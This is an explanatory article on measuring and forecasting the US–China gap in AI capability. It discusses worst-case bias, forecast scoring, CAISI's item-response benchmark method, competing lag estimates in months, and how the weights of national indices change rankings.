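# Comparing Countries' AI Capabilities over Decades, and the Risk of Worst-Case Bias

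## What long-range comparison of AI capability involves, and what worst-case bias is

A long-range comparison of AI capability is an attempt to judge countries' relative strength in artificial intelligence years or decades from now. Most of the public argument concerns the United States and China. Some analysts measure what exists today and extend the trend. Others study the habits and institutions of both rivals, write out possible futures to test plans against, or have people play the two sides in a game. Analysts using any of these methods can overrate or underrate a rival, and since the Cold War the usual complaint has been that they overrate it. In the best-known case, American politicians warned around 1960 of a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that did not exist. Worst-case bias is a systematic tendency to report a rival as stronger, or an outcome as worse, than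 the evidence supports, so a single mistaken estimate does not establish it.

### Who makes the comparisons, and who acts on them

The US Congress has required the Pentagon to report annually on China's armed forces for twenty-five years. The 2025 edition is *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), published by the Department of War, the name the Defense Department now uses. *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (DefenseScoop, 2025) reprinted its main finding on AI, that Chinese work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, narrowed the performance gap with the leading American models during 2024. Congress received the report in the last days of 2025, when the evidence was already a year old.

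U.S. spy agencies also publish a yearly assessment. In March 2026 the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China the most capable competitor in AI and wrote that China aims to take over global leadership by 2030. The document deals mainly with the coming year. In the foreword, the agencies warned against treating every problem in the world as a direct threat, and also against underrating real threats.

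Testing bodies compare the models directly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, runs Chinese and American models on the same tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) placed a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek about eight months behind the most capable American models. In July CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published a joint test of another Chinese model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which measures, among other things, how often a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Universities and institutes also publish rankings. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), part of the institute's yearly AI Index, reported that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the best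 American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March. CAISI published its eight-month estimate only weeks later, but the two bodies had used different measures.

Companies and consultancies also make comparisons, often accompanied by a request. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes two possible states of the US–China contest in 2028 and asks Washington to tighten its export controls, the rules that bar sales of the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. It argues that acting now could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Because Anthropic would gain from rules that hold back its Chinese competitors, there is reason to check its figures, though they are not necessarily wrong.

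Export controls are the decision most clearly tied to these comparisons. Kyle Chan, a China specialist who testified to a House committee in April, judged in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that the controls slow Chinese laboratories now but will probably speed up China's own chip industry later. He also used the comparison to argue for research money, especially for computing time at American universities, which cannot buy as much as private firms can. Military budgets are also tied to such comparisons. Late in 2026 a Washington consultancy, the Long Term Strategy Group, estimated that China had spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. According to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*, the estimate came out while Congress was debating a $1.5 trillion military request.

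The newest of these decisions is how fast to build AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their companies lead China's. If policymakers accept that, a four-month error in the estimated lead would make them allow four months too much or too little slowdown. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and recounts in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer.

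### Three things called "AI capability"

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "AI capability" to mean different things. It can mean the best models a country's laboratories have. It can also mean the resources behind those models, such as chips, money, researchers and electricity. Or it can mean what the country's economy and armed forces actually do with AI, which depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use.

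A country can rank differently on each. On models, Chan put China several months or more behind. On money, he compared the $650 billion that four American technology companies planned to spend in 2026 with Alibaba's plan to spend $53 billion over three years. China did better on electricity, another resource, adding over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American data centres struggle to get power. On use, there is evidence for both sides. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. But downloads can come from developers anywhere who want a cheap model, so they are weak evidence of whether factories in China run on AI.

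Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues for treating use separately. His paper *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024) argues that assessments of national strength lean towards counting new inventions and neglect how widely a country adopts them. His shorter essay *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) illustrates the mistake with the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970. American officials worried that the Soviets were producing about twice as many science PhDs, and by 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country. It also launched the first satellite. Yet when researchers compared countries across nine technologies, the Soviet Union came first at pioneering them and last at spreading them through its economy. CIA analysts had seen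 this, writing in 1969 that the average Soviet technology in use did not match that of the United States or Western Europe in any major branch of industry.

Ding thinks China has a similar problem today, because it is much less able to spread new technology than to invent it. As one indicator, he counted the universities able to train ordinary AI engineers, defined as those employing at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference. For 2020–21 he found 29 in China and 159 in the United States. The threshold is crude and the data predate the present generation of models, so the figures are better evidence for keeping the three senses apart than for where China stands in late 2026.

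Qian traces many misleading claims about China's AI to people mistaking ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole landscape. For example, China's government aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. A reader who counts that goal as a capability overstates what China can do, even though the source reported the goal accurately.

### Why decades are harder than months

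Researchers can check CAISI's test of a model by running the model again. That isn't possible for a claim about 2045, because the models don't exist yet. Today's tests may not last that long either. Stanford HAI reports that tests meant to stay difficult for years now become useless within months, because the best models answer nearly everything correctly. An analyst therefore can't yet say which test to use to compare two countries' AI capabilities twenty years from now.

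Small errors in an assumed growth rate also compound over time. If a rival's stock of AI chips grows by 20 per cent a year and an analyst assumes 30, the estimate will be about 8 per cent too high after one year and about five times the true figure after twenty.

Forecasters also disagree about how quickly a new capability turns into power. Anthropic expects AI that transforms economies and armies to arrive by 2028, and holds that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding replied in May in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter, ChinAI. He wrote that more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to spread. Electricity changed armies slowly, and mostly through communications, transport and supply rather than spectacular weapons. He concedes that AI could be different if it speeds up its own development,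 but he cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's work. One small team using current tools is weak evidence about the next twenty years. The historical record is better evidence, though it includes no technology that could do research on itself.

The best policy depends on the timeline. If the decisive period is the next two years, a chip ban that slows China today looks attractive even if it leads China to build its own chip industry. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, that side effect matters much more. Two analysts who agree on every present-day measurement can therefore recommend opposite policies because they expect different timelines.

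A rival also reacts to what other countries do. By Chan's account, American controls pushed Beijing to make self-sufficiency in chips a priority, and a forecast that assumed China's effort would stay the same would have been wrong partly because Washington acted. Analysts also get very little practice at twenty-year forecasts, because each one takes twenty years to check, and by then its author has usually moved on.

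### Signed error, and four ways of being too high

To ask whether estimates lean one way, one needs a score that records direction. Signed error does this:

signed error = ln(estimate ÷ actual value)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a rival turns out to make 50 thousand advanced chips in some year. An analyst who predicted 100 thousand scores ln(100/50) = +0.69, an overstatement. One who predicted 25 thousand scores ln(25/50) = −0.69, an understatement. Both were out by a factor of two, and the scores are equal and opposite, as they should be. Plain percentages would record +100 and −50, and the average of the two would show an upward lean that does not exist.

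For some quantities, a larger number means a weaker rival. One example is capability lag, the time between one country's models reaching a level of performance and another's reaching it. If an analyst estimates that a rival is four months behind when it is really eight, the analyst has overstated the rival's capability, but the formula gives −0.69, which would indicate an understatement. Inverting the fraction for lags corrects the sign.

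Suppose a document reports 100,000 chips when the evidence supports 50,000. The overestimate could have arisen in at least four ways.

The estimate may be biased, meaning that something in the analyst's method or incentives pushes it up and will push the next one up too. Or it may just be noisy, in which case an unreliable method happened to give a high number this time and may give 25 next time.

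The third possibility is that nobody means the figure as a forecast. The analysts think 50 is most likely, but the ministry prepares for 100 because under-preparing would be worse than over-preparing, and decision theory gives a formula for how much to prepare. This is worst-case planning, and it doesn't require a false belief about the world. The 100 should still be labeled as a planning figure, because an analyst who finds it in a file next year may mistake it for an estimate.

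The last is public exaggeration, or threat inflation, which means publicly claiming more danger than the evidence justifies. During the budget debate that CBS News described, President Trump wrote that China was spending "over 4 Trillion Dollars", including subsidies, on its military. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put Chinese military spending in 2025 at $336 billion, about a twelfth of that. Specialists can also disagree about whether an estimate is inflated. Some defence academics think the Long Term Strategy Group's founder and other researchers overstate Chinese spending because of how they adjust for China's lower prices.

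Real statements often fall between these types. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, from June 2026, the security specialist Alex Stamos said of Chinese laboratories: "It is quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good." This is a sensible reason to prepare for surprises, but as an estimate of Chinese capability it gives no size or probability, and no test of a published model could count against it.

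### Why one miss proves nothing

Two imaginary forecasters each make five predictions of a quantity that turns out to be 50 every time. The first predicts 80, 70, 100, 60 and 75. Her predictions are biased upward, with signed log errors that average +0.42, so she typically predicts about 1.5 times the actual value. The second predicts 100, 25, 70, 36 and 50. His errors are about as large as hers, but they fall on both sides and average almost exactly zero, so his predictions are noisy rather than biased. Both forecasters predicted 100 once, and someone who saw only that prediction could not tell who made it.

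An unbiased forecaster overshoots about half the time, so one overshoot is not evidence of bias. Five in a row would happen by luck one time in 32, and ten in a row about one time in a thousand. These odds assume that the forecasts are independent, and in this field they often are not. If ten institutes all start from the same guess about Chinese chip production, their ten overshoots are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

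A long run of overestimates does not prove worst-case bias, because the bias depends on what the evidence supported at the time, while signed error compares the estimate with what happened. A careful analyst can overestimate because of events nobody could have foreseen, but that explanation becomes less plausible when the overestimates span many forecasts on different subjects and in different years.

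### Scoring probabilities

Many judgements about rivals are probabilities rather than quantities, and these need a different kind of score. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an analyst is well calibrated and gives each of ten events a 70 per cent chance, about seven should happen. A single event isn't enough to judge an analyst's calibration, because if she gave it 70 per cent and it didn't happen, she may have been wrong or only unlucky.

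The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. A 90 per cent forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Someone who knows nothing can score 0.25 by answering 50 per cent to every question.

Professionals find that last number hard to beat. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) draws on more than 60,000 judgements from nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials of over forty NATO allies and partners. When officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 57 per cent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.28, and 68 per cent of them would have scored better by answering "50 per cent" every time. These were quick survey answers, mostly about present facts, so they measure officials'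 instincts, not finished intelligence work. David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts and found that these analysts were instead too cautious.

Overconfidence can go in either direction, since an official can also be overconfident that a rival will fail. Friedman's other finding, a bias towards false positives, is closer to worst-case bias. A false positive means judging a statement true, or an event likely, when it is not. He asked some officials for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 questions built this way they added up to 110. People tend to overestimate the chance that whichever statement they are given is true. Asking "Will China overtake the United States in AI by 2035?" would therefore draw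 answers that are too high, and so would asking whether the United States will still be ahead. Officials whose job is to look for threats are mostly asked the first kind of question.

The harm false positives do depends on the base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. Suppose an agency receives 100 reports of secret breakthroughs in a rival's laboratories, and experience suggests that five of them are true. If the agency believes all five true reports and a fifth of the 95 false ones, it will believe 24 reports, of which 19 are false.

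## Measuring the gap between countries today

Most comparisons of American and Chinese AI start from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with checkable answers that can be given to any model. One model rarely gets the highest raw score on all of them. In late 2025 the US testing centre CAISI examined Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It did slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5 on a set of school mathematics problems, 93 per cent to 92, and much worse on a set of hacking challenges, 40 per cent to 74. CAISI concluded that Kimi K2 Thinking trailed the leading American models but gave no overall figure for the gap. By May 2026 CAISI was giving an overall figure, measured in months.

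### From test scores to months

CAISI borrowed item response theory from educational testing. Examiners use it to work out how able each student is, and how hard each question is, from a record of who got what right. CAISI treats AI models as the students. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

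A model whose capability θ equals a task's difficulty solves the task half the time. If θ exceeds the difficulty by 1, the chance is 73 per cent, and if it exceeds it by 2, 88 per cent. A computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the observed successes and failures.

Under this formula the odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). The difference in θ between two models therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, easy or hard, in mathematics or hacking. This lets CAISI put all the models on one scale. Real models do not quite fit this pattern, as the Kimi K2 Thinking scores show, so a model's overall score depends on the mix of tasks.

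For DeepSeek V4 Pro, NIST fitted the formula to results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It weighted five domains equally (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally. Of the nine benchmarks it reported for DeepSeek V4, three were in mathematics and one was in abstract reasoning, so the abstract reasoning test counted as much as the three mathematics tests together. Someone who cared mainly about software would choose different weights and get a different score.

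On CAISI's scale, a difference of 400 points means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The gap of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as good, since 10^(460/400) is about 14. GPT-5.5's predicted chance of success is 93 per cent on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, and about 61 per cent on one that DeepSeek V4 solves one time in ten. Each score has a 95 per cent margin of 28 points either way, which puts the ratio of odds between 11 and 18 if the two errors are independent.

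To convert points to months, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date and fits a straight line through the American frontier models, which it defines as those that scored higher than every earlier American model. The lag is the number of months between the date when the American line reached the Chinese model's score and the Chinese model's release. DeepSeek V4 scored about the same as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. American scores rose by roughly 460 points in those eight months, or about 57 a month, so a 28-point error in DeepSeek's score would change the lag by only half a month, much less than the choice of tests can.

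### Two months, five months or eight

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open-weight models, gets a similar result using the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a private testing firm. On hacking alone, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the British AI Security Institute (AISI), put V4 Pro level with a model five months older.

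| Who measured | Which tests | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Benchmarks it chose for its own report | About 2 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis's index | 2.2 months |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| NIST | Five domains, including unpublished tests | About 8 months |

AISI's overall estimate is that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, based on a newer Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months before it. On longer exercises, which involve breaking into a simulated company network step by step, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the longer exercises as weaker evidence because it has few of them. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones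 rather than Chinese models with American ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the gap it measures is nearly the same as the gap between the countries, but it leaves out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

Part of the disagreement comes from held-out tests, whose questions the testers keep private. A company can train a model on public questions, sometimes by accident, and the model's score then overstates how well it would do on new ones. DeepSeek V4 came within seven points of GPT-5.5 on all six of CAISI's public benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding. It scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and 46 against 79 on ARC-AGI-2, a mostly private set of abstract puzzles. *How far behind are open models?* reports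 the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

Secrecy may not fully explain why private tests show larger gaps. CAISI's hacking puzzles are public, yet DeepSeek V4 scored an estimated 32 per cent on them, against 71 for the other model. The tests with large gaps are also hard enough that even the best models have room to improve, whereas both models scored close to full marks in mathematics. Another reason may be that testers tend to keep their hardest and newest tests private.

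Companies also choose which benchmark results to publish. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, its July 2026 model, which beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) classified 24 of the 35 as tests of vision or of agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. None of the 35 tested hacking or work with very long documents. Even if all the scores are accurate, they may not show which model is stronger overall.

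Observers disagree about whether Chinese developers go further and tune their models to the tests. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and so a competitor, called Kimi K3 brittle in a way that suggested "benchmaxxing", or training for benchmarks at the expense of general ability. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* treats Z.ai's published scores as genuine and explains them by the model's narrower scope. It argues that GLM-5.3 is probably built for fewer uses than its American rivals and handles only text, which makes high scores on selected tests easier to reach. On that account, the scores overstate how close China is to the United States across the whole range of uses.

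Scores also depend on how hard testers work to draw out a model's ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a special prompt that its developer supplies. CAISI used the prompt. It also ran Chinese models on their developers' recommended settings, and gave every model the same budget of text to work with and the same general-purpose agent software. A developer testing its own model can adapt all of this to it. AISI did no such tuning and says its results probably understate open-weight models slightly. If CAISI's standard software suits American models better, its estimate of the lag is also too long. American companies switched off their outer layer of safeguards for CAISI's capability tests, so refusals should have lowered their models' scores very little.

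### Who is doing the testing

DeepSeek and Z.ai sell models and want to look close to the frontier. CAISI is also under pressure, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which writes the rules on exporting chips to China. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quoted Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." CAISI therefore has a reason to find a large gap, though an agency that wants a larger budget also has a reason to make the rival look close.

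In August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick to complain that one head of CAISI had lost the job after four days and another had resigned after three months. He also asked about press reports that officials had blocked the centre from publishing some assessments (Khanna, 2026). If the press reports are right, the published evaluations could be a skewed sample even if each one is sound, and outsiders can't tell in which direction.

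One objection to CAISI's eight-month estimate is that CAISI picked tests on which Chinese models do badly. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. That rules out picking after the fact, but a list fixed in advance can still favour one side. The list has also changed since then, and the 15 benchmarks behind the July assessment of GLM-5.2 leave out abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 had done poorly. That assessment found GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. It is hard to say how much of the change from eight months to six came from better Chinese models and how much from the different tests.

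Another objection is that outsiders cannot rerun an unpublished test. CAISI partly answered this by reproducing DeepSeek's published result on one public science benchmark, to show that it had set the model up correctly. This is a good check on the setup, but it does not validate PortBench.

CAISI's formula is also open to question because it assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts scores well. The research institute Epoch AI lets this sharpness vary between benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. That is close to CAISI's estimate of eight months, and because Epoch AI used a different formula and different tests, the agreement supports CAISI's figure better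 than any of CAISI's own checks do. CAISI and AISI also each found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was about level with that of Opus 4.6, a model four months older.

### What a 2.7 per cent gap means

Stanford's AI Index reported a gap of 2.7 per cent for March 2026, based on scores from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the scores as 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the leading Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. The percentage is the 39-point difference divided by the Chinese model's score.

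That percentage has no real meaning, because the zero on a points scale like Arena's is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model, the models would be no different, but the gap would become 8 per cent. The same calculation on CAISI's scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 gives 58 per cent. The 39-point gap itself is meaningful, because Arena follows the chess-rating convention that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 39-point lead therefore implies that people preferred the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. That lead is small, but it measures which answers people like to read, and much of what they ask a chatbot is easy for every leading model. They may hardly notice a difference that would decide whether an agent can finish a week's programming.

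In October, Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, reported that the gap had fallen to 3 per cent, from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. The figure compares scores on one benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 81.1 and an Anthropic model 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. LiveBench has a real zero, so a percentage makes more sense here than on a scale without one. But gaps shrink on any test as scores approach 100, and it would be just as fair to say that DeepSeek's model lost 14 per cent more marks than Anthropic's. Only three of the 15 models ranked in the same analysis were Chinese.

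The Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported the number under the headline *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), while Mint's headline was about a threat to American dominance. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, on hacking tests, the best open-weight model matched the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. Both findings can be true because the first covers general test questions and the second covers a difficult speciality.

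### Kimi K3 and the months since

Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026 and ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index. By September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models in the meantime. A country's rank on any given day depends a good deal on which companies have released models most recently.

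To estimate Kimi K3's lag in months, scaling01 found the American models scoring just above and just below it and counted back to their release dates. This gave 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's, using a preliminary Epoch score for Kimi K3. Fitting trend lines, as CAISI does, gave 2.9 and 6.1 months. Estimates for this one model therefore ranged from about one to six months, depending on the index and the method. scaling01 trusts Epoch's index more because Artificial Analysis sets its weights by hand and gives 58 per cent of the weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. CAISI's equal weighting of domains is open to the same criticism.

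A week after the release, CAISI and AISI published their joint test of Kimi K3's hacking ability, which gave scores but no estimate of its lag in months. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The testers estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, which may be why they did not estimate a lag. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21 per cent on ExploitBench two weeks earlier, so differences in set-up or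 scoring can shift a result by a few points.

The gap seems to have widened again in the autumn. *The Epoch Brief* reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on Epoch's index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A few weeks earlier, Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, which Epoch called the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. On Artificial Analysis's index, Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Part of that gap exists because Artificial Analysis had just changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one for made-up answers. Tom's Hardware also mentions a lag of up to nine months, but that is a guess about what tighter chip rules may do.

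Estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI circulating in early December are close together. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that Heffernan cites, both give six and a half. These are probably not independent measurements, since the Institute for Progress used Epoch's index and the others may well have too.

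Epoch AI's index has its own uncertainty. In its data for May, Epoch gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 152, with a range from 148 to 159. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, at 150, and GPT-5.5, at 158, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Some of the error is probably common to all the models and cancels when they are compared, but a lag for a single model on a single date is still much less certain than an average over several years. Mantell and Stewart also warn about the underlying benchmarks. Of the eight Epoch had just reviewed, it could verify one, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

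A lag also doesn't show how fast a country would move on its own. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its laboratories could not train on American models' answers or copy methods that American laboratories had already proven.

### Models that nobody outside has tested

All of these measurements date a capability from the day a company releases it. Companies finish models earlier than that, and the delay differs between them. If American laboratories take longer than Chinese ones to release what they have built, the measured lag comes out too short:

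measured lag = true lag + Chinese release delay − American release delay

If a Chinese company released a model one month after finishing it and an American company waited three months, a true lag of seven months would look like five. A comparison based on release dates would then overstate China's capability.

There is some evidence that American release delays have grown. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company announced it for a limited group of users on 7 April. Fable 5, which scaling01 takes to be a smaller relative of Mythos with almost the same score on Epoch's scale, was released to the public in June, three and a half months after staff had Mythos. scaling01 argues that American laboratories are holding back their strongest models because of legal uncertainty, and that their longer safety testing alone could add a month to the true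 gap.

An unreleased American model doesn't change the lag of a Chinese model well below it, because the lag depends on when an American model first reached the Chinese model's level. The unreleased model starts to matter when a Chinese model reaches its level. Testers can reduce this problem by getting early access to unreleased models. CAISI's July comparison included Mythos Preview, which scored 57 per cent on ExploitBench against 41 per cent for GPT-5.5. A test of public models alone would have left out this result.

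Chinese laboratories may hold models back too, which would make China look further behind than it is. But most of them release their best models for anyone to download, some within weeks of announcing them, so the more likely error at present is that public tests make China look somewhat closer than it is. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese laboratories can't learn from a hidden American model, so longer release delays could widen the true gap without changing the measured one.

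### Adding everything up into one national score

Benchmarks measure only models, so some researchers combine many indicators into a national index that also covers resources and everyday use. The best-known of these, Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, ranked the United States first and China second in its 2024 edition. Users can change the indicators' weights.

It can be worth changing an index's weights, and this is easy to see with a smaller index. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) gave the United States 68.1 points out of 100 and China 59.4. It scored each country on seven dimensions and combined the scores using weights chosen partly by expert judgement: 20 per cent each for research and for industry, 15 each for technical performance and for education and talent, and 10 each for AI in science, for policy and governance, and for social impact. The United States led on six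 dimensions, and China led on social impact, which measures how far AI has spread into daily life.

Dividing a country's points on each dimension by that dimension's weight gives its unweighted score, which can then be reweighted. In the table below, dimensions not mentioned keep their original weights relative to one another.

| Weighting | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Yin's own weights | 68.1 | 59.4 |
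| All seven dimensions equal | 68.3 | 60.6 |
| Policy and governance left out | 65.9 | 60.1 |
| Technical performance and industry only, half each | 80.0 | 61.3 |
| Social impact raised to 40 per cent | 59.1 | 62.9 |
| Computing power added, at 20 per cent | 68.9 | 49.5 |

The ranking stays the same under most of these changes, but the size of the lead varies. China moves ahead once social impact gets more than about 31 per cent of the weight. An analyst who thinks that using AI matters more than inventing it might defend such a weight, although the social impact indicators, which include Chinese government surveys of adoption and counts of industrial robots, only loosely measure how well a country uses AI. The last row adds computing power, which the index leaves out and so in effect gives a weight of zero. Bogaart and her co-authors reported that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing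 capacity since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, and the row uses those shares as scores. Adding computing power more than doubles the American lead.

The measured gap also depends on how indicators are scored within each dimension. Li and Yin set a fixed floor and ceiling for every indicator. American private investment in AI in 2024 was nearly 12 times China's. If the floor is zero and the ceiling is the American figure, the United States scores 100 and China about 8. Doubling the ceiling changes the scores to 50 and about 4, which halves the gap even though neither country's investment has changed.

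Size also raises a country's score on an index like this. Li and Yin scored seven regions of China separately, and the highest, around Shanghai, got 40.0, compared with 59.4 for the country as a whole. A national average can't be higher than the highest regional score, so much of the index must measure totals. That is reasonable for judging a country's weight in the world, but it is a poor measure of how good its typical company or laboratory is.

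Adding the scores also assumes that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Tran (2026) objects to this in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on national control over AI, arguing that technical capability and public accountability are different things and neither can replace the other. Some resources can't replace each other either. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that cheap power doesn't make up for the advanced chips China lacks. An additive index would still give China extra points for the electricity.

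## Projecting the comparison decades ahead

Forecasting from a comparison of today's models requires assuming that something will stay the same. Some analysts assume that a recent trend will continue. Others start from what laboratories need, such as chips, engineers and money, and use it to estimate each country's future AI capabilities. Psychologists have also asked experts for probability forecasts and scored them 25 years later.

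### Drawing a line through two points

On Arena, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.26 per cent in January 2024 and by 1.70 per cent in February 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The lead had shrunk by 0.58 percentage points a month, which suggests the forecast

American lead = 1.70 − 0.58 × t

where t is the number of months after February 2025. On this line China takes the lead in early May 2025 and is almost 6 per cent ahead by March 2026. In fact the best American model was still 2.7 per cent ahead that month, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The forecast overstated China by more than 8 points. It was not a silly forecast, because American and Chinese models did trade first place several times after early 2025. The mistake was to assume that a gap closing quickly would go on past zero at the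 same speed.

The two editions measure slightly different things, though. For February 2025, the later edition gives an American lead of only 0.4 per cent and lists a different leading American model (OpenAI's o1 instead of one of Google's). Its scores come from a version of the Arena rankings with "style control", which adjusts for the length and formatting of answers and which the earlier edition does not mention. The published figures therefore don't form a single series. But the later edition's own figures show the American lead growing from 0.4 to 2.7 per cent over those 13 months, so the projected line fails on a consistent measure too.

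Journalists have compared less similar numbers. The Next Web (2026) compared the 2.7 per cent gap with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023. Those older figures are differences in the share of questions that models answered correctly on other tests, so one kind of gap can't be subtracted from the other. On one of those tests, a general-knowledge exam called MMLU, the gap fell from 17.5 points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 at the end of 2024. Extending that trend in a straight line would have put China ahead within a week, but the gap had narrowed because both countries' models were approaching the maximum score.

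Many curves also fit the same two points. If the lead shrinks by a constant proportion each month, the 2025 edition's figures give an American lead of 0.3 per cent in March 2026, and China never overtakes. This assumption is reasonable if the follower is partly copying the leader, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. The resulting projection was closer to the actual figure than the straight line was, but it still overstated China's position. Over a decade, the choice of starting dates matters most. A straight line through the 13 months to February 2025 puts China 68 per cent ahead by early 2035, while one through the next 13 months puts the United States about 22 per cent ahead.

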